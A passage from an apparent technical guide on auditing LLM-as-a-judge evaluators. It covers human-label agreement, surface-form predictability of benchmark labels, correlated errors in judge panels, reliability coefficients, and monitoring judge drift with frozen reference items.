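Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations and agreed on 72 (90%), mostly that there was no defect. One found a defect in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Their kappa was 0.61. A gate that flagged nothing would have agreed with the second annotator on 71 of the 80 conversations (89%), but with a kappa of zero.

The model behind the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the rubric had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the judge scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores, because it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Nobody checked the notes against human labels, so it is unclear how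 many were correct. The comparison with people showed that the gate missed defects, but the researchers had to read the logs and the code to find out why.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't reliably recover the true defect rate from a gate like this. If the gate reports no defects, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. If it reports some, the estimate depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. Suppose the gate flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of the defective ones. The true defect rate is 50% if it never raises a false alarm, but 33% if it flags 5% of sound conversations.

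Rare defects also make the catch rate hard to measure. If 1% of outputs are defective, a random sample of 500 contains about five defects. A judge that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of such defects, at 95% confidence.

Labelling mainly the outputs that the judge failed saves effort but inflates the catch rate. Suppose a judge fails 200 of 1,000 outputs, of which 160 are bad, and passes 800, of which 40 are bad. It has caught 160 of 200 bad outputs, or 80%. If people label all 200 failures but only 80 of the passes, they will find about 4 bad outputs among the passes, and the catch rate will appear to be 160 out of 164, or 98%. The auditor can correct this by counting each labelled pass ten times, since people labelled one in ten. The corrected figure is still uncertain because it depends on about four missed defects.

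### Labels that surface form can predict

Surface features such as length and punctuation can partly predict the labels in MT-Bench and in other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tried their simple predictors on five public sets of labels. Four of the sets consist of pairs, where guessing would be right half of the time.

| Label set | Labels that surface form reproduced |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
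| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

The range of 55% to 67% covers four of the five sets. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses rather than pairs, and surface form predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

Chen and colleagues measure how much a label set can reveal by its *validation power*, which is people's agreement with each other minus the predictor's agreement. Zheng and colleagues report that humans agreed with each other on MT-Bench about 80% of the time, so a judge has only about 13 percentage points of raw agreement in which to show that it judges more than surface form. When validation power is close to zero, even very high agreement is no evidence of validity.

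Attempts to remove such patterns can create new ones. RewardBench tried to stop judges from scoring higher by preferring long answers, and as a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench did better by writing each answer in three styles and comparing them in every combination, so style gives little help overall.

These figures don't prove that judges rely on surface form. The predictors were trained on other items from the same set, and in the two cases where Chen and colleagues could apply them to a different set, they did much worse. Longer answers may also be better, in which case length predicts the votes because it tracks quality. An auditor can learn more by training such a predictor on the evaluation's own labels and then checking the judge on the items the predictor gets wrong. A judge that still agrees with people on those items must be using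 something beyond the predictor's features.

### Outputs with more than one right label

Some outputs have no single right label. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, but a rater who sees both readings still has to choose one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this forced choice discards information that can't be recovered.

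Suppose 40% of raters label a comment "toxic" and 60% label it "not toxic". The second group may all think "not toxic" is the only reasonable answer. Or half of them may think both answers are reasonable and have happened to choose that one, in which case 70% of all raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. The recorded labels are the same in both cases, but a moderator who wants to hide any comment that most people think could reasonably be called toxic would keep this one in the first case and hide it in the second.

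A judge can recognise the same readings of an item as people do and still disagree with their labels, because it chooses between those readings differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on eleven rating tasks, asking each model for its single choice and, separately, for every answer it considered reasonable. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's single choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers accounted for all the reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at matching human decisions about which outputs to hide.

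The existing datasets recorded only which answer each person chose, so the researchers assumed how often that person would also have accepted the other answer. They repeated the analysis over a range of assumed rates. The experiment shows that forced choices can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge, but it can't show how often this happens.

The simplest remedy is to write instructions that settle the unclear cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option for outputs where both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can tick every answer they consider reasonable. For an existing set of forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that collecting both a forced choice and all the reasonable answers on 100 items worked almost as well as having the full information.

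### Faulty references and questions the judge can't answer

Raters and judges often work from a reference answer, so a mistake in the reference can mislead both. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. For the researchers' own benchmark, finance professionals spent about an hour writing and checking each question and its answer.

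The judges agreed with the experts much more when they had a correct reference answer. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa between judges and experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with one written by a person, and 0.21 with one that a person had deliberately made wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could outperform GPT-4o as a judge when it had a human-written reference and GPT-4o had none.

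A judge that relies on its own knowledge is unreliable on questions it can't answer. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references and chose between a correct and an incorrect response, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Newer models can answer many more of these questions, but every judge has questions it can't answer, and evaluators of strong systems are likely to ask them. An auditor can have the judge's model answer the evaluation's questions, then report the judge's error rates separately for the questions it got right and wrong, because an average over mostly easy questions would hide the errors on hard ones.

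### Errors that more labels don't reveal

If the judge and the raters make the same mistake, it counts as agreement. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs are bad, and 8 of them are convincing enough to fool both the raters and the judge. The raters label only 12 outputs as bad. If the judge catches 11 of those 12, its measured specificity is 92%, but it has caught only 11 of the 20 bad outputs, or 55%. Testing ten times as many outputs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 92%. Better evidence could help, for instance from raters who have more expertise, can see the full record or can run the code.

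Mistakes that only the raters make have the opposite effect. If people mislabel 10% of outputs at random, a perfect judge agrees with them only 90% of the time. Imperfect labels can therefore make a judge look better or worse than it is, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which. Re-grading a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* did, gives some idea of which.

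The conclusion also applies only to the systems whose outputs people labelled. As with frozen reference items, labelling more outputs from the old systems would not reveal errors that the judge makes only on a new system's outputs.

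## Agreement among judges and other statistics that need no labels

Human labels can take weeks to collect, so many auditors look for evidence in the verdicts instead. They run a second judge and count how often the two agree, let a panel of judges vote, or compute a reliability coefficient from one judge's scores. When two judges disagree on an item that has a single right verdict, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong verdict. A reliability coefficient may depend more on the items than on the judge.

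### What a second judge can show

Suppose two judges label outputs as good or bad and disagree on 20% of them. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those outputs, so their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one judge has an error rate of 10% or more. Their error rates could be much higher, because both judges could be wrong on all the outputs where they agree.

Judges can agree because they share a bias, but some evaluators still treat high agreement as evidence of validity. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, four judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.984 (identical rankings give 1). The paper suggests that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may be right, but the coefficient could be just as high if all four judges favoured longer answers.

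Judges that agree with each other sometimes agree with people too. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used two judges to decide whether models had refused to help with research misconduct. The judges had a kappa of 0.942 with each other, and 0.857 and 0.868 with human labels on a sample of 1,000 responses.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges rated how comprehensive a piece of legal reasoning was, and they agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the people). But each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score, partly because the human labels were so noisy. With an alpha of 0.09, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three annotators.

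### How many votes a panel is worth

The value of a panel's majority vote depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose a panel has *k* judges with equal error rates. Write 1 when a judge is wrong on an item and 0 when it is right. If these errors have variance *σ*² for each judge and correlation *ρ* between any two judges, the variance of the panel's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right].$$

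For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 annotators served as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

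$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

Adding similar judges would barely help, because the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2.6 here. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

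However, finding the best judge requires labels, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who has none. A panel can also outperform every one of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to validate e-commerce labels, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations outperformed each combination alone, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes dependence between judges to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. *SynthAVE* found a larger gap, 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

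Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 judges. At those correlations, five votes are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, which explains why Qwen3-1.7B gained only two points from five votes. For MiniMax judges, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were worth 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes.

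Calculating the effective number of votes this way requires labels, because the auditor has to know which verdicts were wrong. The auditor can correlate the votes themselves without labels, but the correlation can't show whether judges agree because they make the same errors or because they are all accurate. Nine perfect judges would always vote alike, so the formula would give an effective number of one vote.

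### When the whole panel is wrong

An A/B test shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked judges to pick the winners of real A/B tests from screenshots. Each judge voted 16 times per test. The study is by a company that sells such predictions.

| Judges compared | Kappa with each other | Kappa of each with the real winners |
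|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.21 and 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with two different prompts | 0.88 | 0.21 and 0.18 |

Votes from the same judge had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.51, so 16 votes give only as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Votes agreeing because they were correct can't explain much of this correlation, since the judges were only slightly better than chance at picking the winners. Some of the recorded winners were doubtful, because 44% came from tests without a statistically significant result. But in the largest run, the judge did no better on the significant tests (a kappa of 0.11, versus 0.14 on all tests).

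Unanimous votes were no more trustworthy in a final check on 109 further tests. The judge voted unanimously on 33 of them. An earlier run had also been unanimous on 31 of those 33 and had picked the same winner each time, but the kappa between the 33 calls and the real winners was −0.10. Thirty-three calls are too few to prove that unanimous votes are worthless, and the task may be impossible from screenshots alone. Fifteen human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 but did no better than chance, so their shared beliefs about web design misled them too.

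When judges tend to err in the same direction, a different voting rule can help. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 judges check model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers compared majority voting with a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges call it invalid. For each rule, they measured the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback across six systems with human labels.

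| Voting rule | Largest error | Invalid feedback rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4.8 points | 19.2% |
| Veto by four judges | 2.8 points | 30.9% |

These figures come from data in which the researchers had repaired many missing verdicts. Before the repair, the majority rule was off by as much as 14.8 points, but the repair hardly changed the veto's error.

The veto still accepted 69% of the invalid feedback. Since about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, it wrongly accepted about 5% of all items. It also wrongly rejected about 4%, and its estimates were close mainly because these errors largely cancelled. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes. A veto would make the estimates worse if the judges were too harsh.

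No voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses, and all 14 judges missed about a quarter of the invalid feedback. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges were all more lenient than the study's stricter clinician. Compared with that clinician's labels on 50 answers, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that a panel's votes alone cannot determine the true pass rate if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way. Any set of votes could have come from judges whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so the votes are compatible with any true pass rate from 0% to 100%, however many judges or items there are.

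Some labels are enough to narrow this range. Suppose they show that a judge's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*. If the judge passes a share *q* of outputs, the true share *p* must satisfy

$$\frac{q + b - 1}{b} \leq p \leq \frac{q}{a}.$$

If a judge passes 70% of outputs, with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.80, the true pass rate is between 62.5% and 77.8%.

The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone by assuming that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Kohli's judges violated that assumption, and the model was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Jain and colleagues also estimated error rates and pass rates together. Their estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points without labels, but adding human labels for five systems reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

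### Reliability coefficients that describe the items

Reliability coefficients come from educational testing, where they help to assess exams. KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, applies to a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It is high when outputs that satisfy one line of the checklist tend to satisfy the others. For *K* lines, with a share *p_j* of outputs satisfying line *j* and a variance *s*² in the total scores,

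$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right).$$

The formula has no term for the judge's errors, which can raise or lower the result. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu tested the effect of these errors using short science answers, choosing which of ten claims each would contain so that the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its 210 responses were readable. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones.

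Zhu computed each statistic twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the correct ones. The second value is what a perfect judge would get on the same items.

| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.5223 | 0.5231 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.928 | 1.000 |

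The last three rows use a pass mark of five claims. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary by chance. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same result on a wider set of similar claims. Both were higher for the real judge than for a perfect one, so neither can replace the share of correct decisions.

The near-identical KR-20 values are partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but its errors clustered in the same answers, which raised the value. With only 13 questions in the readable data, the 95% interval for the difference between the two values runs from −0.07 to 0.07.

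A simulation gives stronger evidence that the items can determine the result. Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers were equally good on average to 0.68 when they differed widely. It was also slightly higher for a judge with a 20% error rate on varied answers (0.457) than for a judge with a 10% error rate on more similar answers (0.451).

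Anyone with labels for part of the data can repeat Zhu's comparison. If the coefficient is about the same whether it is computed from the correct labels or from the judge's verdicts, it is no evidence of the judge's quality. The same labels also give the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, which are more useful.

### Statistics that do measure the judge

Some checks can find faults in a judge without labels. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked judges to score answers on five criteria, including correctness, safety and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. When this share is large, the verdict depends on something other than the judge's own rubric scores.

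The researchers also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes behind many scores. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between them. This may be a defect, or good answers may tend to be good in several ways at once. A close match between the criteria and the verdict doesn't prove validity either, because a judge that based all five scores and the verdict on length would match perfectly.

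Item response theory, another method from educational testing, can separate the effect of the prompt from differences between the items. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave each judge the same items with the original prompt and three slightly altered versions, which had typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. In their model, the probability that item *j* scores at least *k* with prompt *p* is

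$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

The quality *θ_j* is the same for every prompt. Each prompt has its own thresholds *β*, which set how strict it is, and its own *α*, which sets how sharply scores respond to quality. If small changes in wording alter *β* or *α*, the judge is unstable.

The method detects instability that a reliability coefficient misses. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same reliability when judging the fluency of summaries, 0.90 and 0.89. But on the study's measure of prompt sensitivity, where values up to 0.10 are acceptable, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60.

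Choi and colleagues also interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability, like KR-20, depends on how much the items differ. Choi and colleagues' results support this objection. All seven judges had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether chat replies were understandable, although most of them exceeded 0.7 on other qualities of the same replies. The items or the yes-or-no scale are a more likely cause of the low reliability than a weakness shared by all seven models.

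The quality *θ* in this model is whatever the judge measures consistently, which may differ from what people mean by quality. On image tasks, the judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with human ratings.

### Using disagreement to choose what to label

Disagreement among judges helps find difficult items. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, and their majority verdict was right 63.1% of the time when they disagreed. About 90% of the panel's errors were on disputed items, but those items made up 68% of the dataset, so labelling them first would find errors only moderately faster than random sampling.

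An evaluator can also accept only the verdicts that a large majority of votes support and leave the rest to people. Dooskin found that requiring at least 80% of the votes to agree raised kappa from 0.11 to 0.31 on statistically significant A/B tests but left about half of all tests undecided. That result is tentative, because Dooskin tried four cut-offs before choosing this one and the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.56.

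An auditor who labels only disputed items will never find the errors that all the judges share. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

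## Re-scoring a frozen set of reference items

The tests so far examine a judge at one moment, but many teams run a judge for months and track the average score of their chatbot or agent. When that average falls, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become harsher. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a product that was fine, or dismiss a real decline as a change in the judge.

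Re-scoring frozen reference items helps show whether the judge has changed, because only a change in the judge can shift their scores. Educational testing uses the same method to check human graders. In NAEP, the national school assessment in the United States, current scorers also grade a pool of responses from an earlier assessment, and comparing the old and new scores shows whether the grading has changed.

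### Betting that the judge has changed

Yitao Li builds a monitor with two alarms. For the product alarm, a cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the alarm sounds if quality falls. The judge alarm monitors the stronger judge. At regular intervals, such as every fifth output, the software picks a random reference item and the stronger judge scores it again.

Scores and human labels both run from 0 to 1. If people gave an item the label *h* and the judge now gives it the score *y*, the gap statistic is

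$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}.$$

The value of *g* is 0.5 when the judge matches the label and lower when the judge is harsher. Before monitoring starts, the team averages *g* over the whole set to get a baseline, *q*₀.

The monitor then bets that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after each re-scored item by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g).$$

The size of the bet, *λ*, depends only on earlier gaps, and a cap on *λ* keeps the stake from falling below zero. A second bet, with the sign reversed, gains when the judge becomes more lenient. Here are four steps of the first bet, with a baseline of 0.55 and, for simplicity, a constant *λ* of 2.

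| Human label | Judge's new score | Gap statistic *g* | Multiplier *e* | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 1.26 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.60 | 2.02 |

If the judge has not changed, *g* averages 0.55, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts, so the team can check the stake after every item without raising the risk of a false alarm. Five rubrics and two directions make ten bets, and the alarm sounds when any stake reaches 100, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 10%.

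Suppose instead that the judge's scores drop by 0.10 on average. The gap statistic then drops by 0.05, and the multiplier averages 1.10. If the multiplier were exactly 1.10 for every bet, the stake would pass 100 after 49 re-scored items, or about 245 outputs. In practice the multiplier varies from bet to bet, which delays the alarm.

Detecting a change in the average doesn't require human labels. Each item's label is the same before and after, so it cancels out, and the judge's old scores would work as well. The labels are useful for telling whether the changed judge is closer to people or further from them.

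### Which alarm to believe

A harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so both alarms may sound. Li allows for this with a guard window of *W* outputs and a rule that gives one of three verdicts:

- "none" if neither alarm sounds;
- "judge" if the judge alarm sounds, unless the product alarm came more than *W* outputs earlier;
- "system" if the product alarm sounds and the judge alarm has not sounded by *W* outputs later.

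Suppose the judge becomes harsher, and the product alarm sounds at output 600 and the judge alarm at output 800. A window of 50 outputs gives the wrong verdict, "system", while a window of 300 gives the right one, "judge". A wider window makes the team wait longer before blaming the product, but it can't raise false judge alarms above 10%, because that limit holds for any length of time.

When both the judge and the product change, the rule is designed to return "judge". This verdict means the team can't trust the product's scores until it has checked the judge, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the product.

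### Results on simulated streams

Li assembled streams of 1,200 outputs from stored scores and changed the judge after output 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.23. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge" on chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

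| Change | Reference items | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 50, one every 20 outputs | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| New model | 200, one every 5 outputs | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 50 | 200, one every 5 outputs | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 300 | 200, one every 5 outputs | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The 60 of 60 result comes from 60 simulated streams of a single model change, so it doesn't show that the method would catch 60 different changes. There was also little risk of mistaking this change for a worse product, because the new model was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a harder test. The product had also got worse in half of the 120 streams with that prompt, and "judge" counted as correct there too.

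If the reference set is sparse, its alarm can go off after the other one, and the monitor then attributes a change in the judge to the product. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and re-scored one of only 50 reference items every 20 outputs, the monitor wrongly returned the verdict "system" in 98 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2.

The usual alternative is a rolling test, which compares recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. On HelpSteer2 it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Each comparison is another chance of a false alarm, and 27 independent comparisons at the 5% level would be enough to reach 75%. The test's comparisons were not independent, because their windows overlapped, but there were up to 240 of them. Li's betting method raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

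These simulations were easier than real use in one respect, because the unchanged judge replayed its stored scores, so it had no noise and the baseline was exact. A live judge's scores vary from run to run, and an error in the baseline would slowly increase the winnings of one of the bets. A team should therefore average several runs of each item before it starts monitoring.

### Origin, order and resolution

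Changing a judge's version often shifts its scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score changed in all five pairs, by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen a drop of 133 points even if the essays were equally good. In simulations, adjusting each version to match human scores on 100 essays removed the false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points 95% of the time.

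A newer judge isn't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive MiniMax releases in nine tests and found no significant difference in accuracy.

An adjustment of the average repairs only one kind of change. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

$$s = g(w \cdot z + b),$$

where *z* holds the judge's assessments of an item on criteria such as soundness and novelty, *w* holds the weight of each criterion, *b* is an overall leniency and *g* (here a function, unrelated to Li's gap statistic) converts the result into the reported score. A new version can change any of the last three.

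| Change | What happens to the scores | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (*b*) | All items move in the same direction and keep their order | Calibrate: convert old scores to the new scale |
| Order (*w*) | Some items trade places | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution (*g*) | Scores bunch together | Withhold the new judge |

Calibration can't correct for a change in how the judge ranks items. If two proposals both scored 6 under the old judge but score 5 and 8 under the new one, no rule for converting old scores to new ones can produce both results.

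Zhang and Yang compared versions of three open-weight models on 48 reference items and on a larger pool of other research proposals. Shifts are in standard deviations. The last two columns show how much of the top 30% changed, first between versions and then between two runs of the same version.

| New version | Shift on reference items | Shift on the pool | Top 30% replaced | Replaced on a repeat run (old, new) |
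|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 24%, 29% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 harsher | 0.11 harsher | 39% | 24%, 11% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 38%, 3% |

Qwen's change was mostly a shift in origin, although its selection also changed somewhat more than repeat runs would explain. Mistral-Small 3.2 lost its resolution, giving 93% of proposals the same score. Its low repeat rate of 3% reflects a fixed rule for breaking ties. A monitor of the average would have flagged this judge as more lenient, which suggests calibration as the fix, but no conversion can restore differences between proposals that all have the same score.

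The loss of resolution depended on the prompt and the task. Paraphrasing the rubric raised the spread of the new Mistral version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the older version's 0.94. On code review, the new version separated correct code from buggy code almost as well as the old one. A team therefore has to run the reference items with its own prompt and draw them from its own domain.

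### A reordering that leaves the average unchanged

Suppose people gave two answers the same label, 0.5. The old judge scored them 0.4 and 0.6, and the new judge scores them 0.6 and 0.4. The judge has reversed its ranking, but the average gap between its scores and the labels is zero both times, so a monitor that tracks only the average gap can't detect the change. If this happens throughout the set, Li's multiplier still averages 1, and the chance of an alarm stays at or below 10% however many times the judge re-scores the items.

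An average score can stay almost the same while many individual scores change. In Li's data, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 by only 0.008, but 30% of the answers received a different score. Some of those changes may be noise, since Li compared single runs.

Gemma is a clearer case, because its shifts on weak and stronger proposals nearly cancelled. Its average shift on the pool was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. When Zhang and Yang divided the proposals by human reviewers' scores, the new version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest.

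A judge that only spread its scores further apart would lower weak proposals and raise strong ones without reordering any, so this reversal alone doesn't show a change of order, although Zhang and Yang treat it as a sign of one. The rankings are better evidence, because their Kendall correlation was 0.51 between versions, compared with 0.70 between repeat runs of the old version and 0.82 between repeat runs of the new one. Each proposal's shift was also repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81 between two measurements, so noise explains little of it.

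The new ranking may be the better one. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' ratings of soundness, while the other five judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.35. A change of order is a reason not to mix old and new scores, but deciding which judge to prefer requires labels.

An auditor can use the same reference items to detect reordering by correlating their old and new scores. The baseline is the correlation between two runs of the old judge, which shows how much reordering noise alone produces.

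### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new version takes over. Their 48 reference items consist of 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The auditor asks three questions in order:

1. Has the resolution collapsed? If more than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, withhold the new judge.
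2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the origin moved? If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change, calibrate.

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 scored the reference items 0.45 standard deviations more harshly than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of decisions changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the two versions disagreed on 33% of decisions, and calibration reduced this to 19%. The audit also recommended calibration for a pair of DeepSeek models, but nobody tested whether it helped.

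Those trials used only the first and third questions. On the reference items, the two GPT versions' rankings correlated at 0.85, slightly below the 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of each version. Applied strictly, the second question would have required rescoring for this pair and for all three open-weight pairs, so it needs some tolerance for small differences, or it will almost never allow calibration.

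Calibration can leave many errors even when it improves a judge's scores. In Sunkavalli's study, Amazon's Nova Lite put 57% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark, according to the human scores. After calibration on 100 essays, it still put 26% on the wrong side.

### Why the size of a shift depends on the items

Gemma became harsher by 0.30 standard deviations on the reference items, but by only 0.11 on the pool. Reference items can also understate a shift, as they did for GPT-5.5, which shifted by 0.45 on the reference items and 0.73 on the pool. Each figure uses the standard deviation of its own set, which may account for part of these differences.

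When a judge's shift varies with item quality, the average shift depends on the mix of items in the set. With Gemma's shifts, the judge would appear 0.24 standard deviations harsher on a set with half its items from the weakest third and a quarter from each of the others. If half came from the strongest third instead, it would appear 0.07 standard deviations more lenient. A constructed set can therefore detect a change, but to measure how far its scores have moved, a team should also rescore a random sample of ordinary outputs.

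Researchers in educational testing have the same problem with human graders. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes sets that have equal numbers of responses at each score, sets that follow the original distribution of scores, and mixtures of the two. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the choice of set can make both the exact-agreement rate and the usual *t*-statistic misleading. Weighting the items to match the full distribution corrects the expected value of each statistic, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

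### Choosing the items

The reference set should cover the whole range of scores. Gemma 3 scored all its reference items between 6 and 8, and a straight line fitted to such a narrow range is unreliable outside it. Zhang and Yang's fitted line would have converted an old score of 4 into −1.7, which is below the bottom of the scale.

Items with extreme scores are less useful than those in between, because an item that already has the top score can't show that the judge has become more lenient. A related problem affects pairwise benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that a strong opponent, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those comparisons didn't show which of the others was better. Middling opponents produced more accurate rankings.

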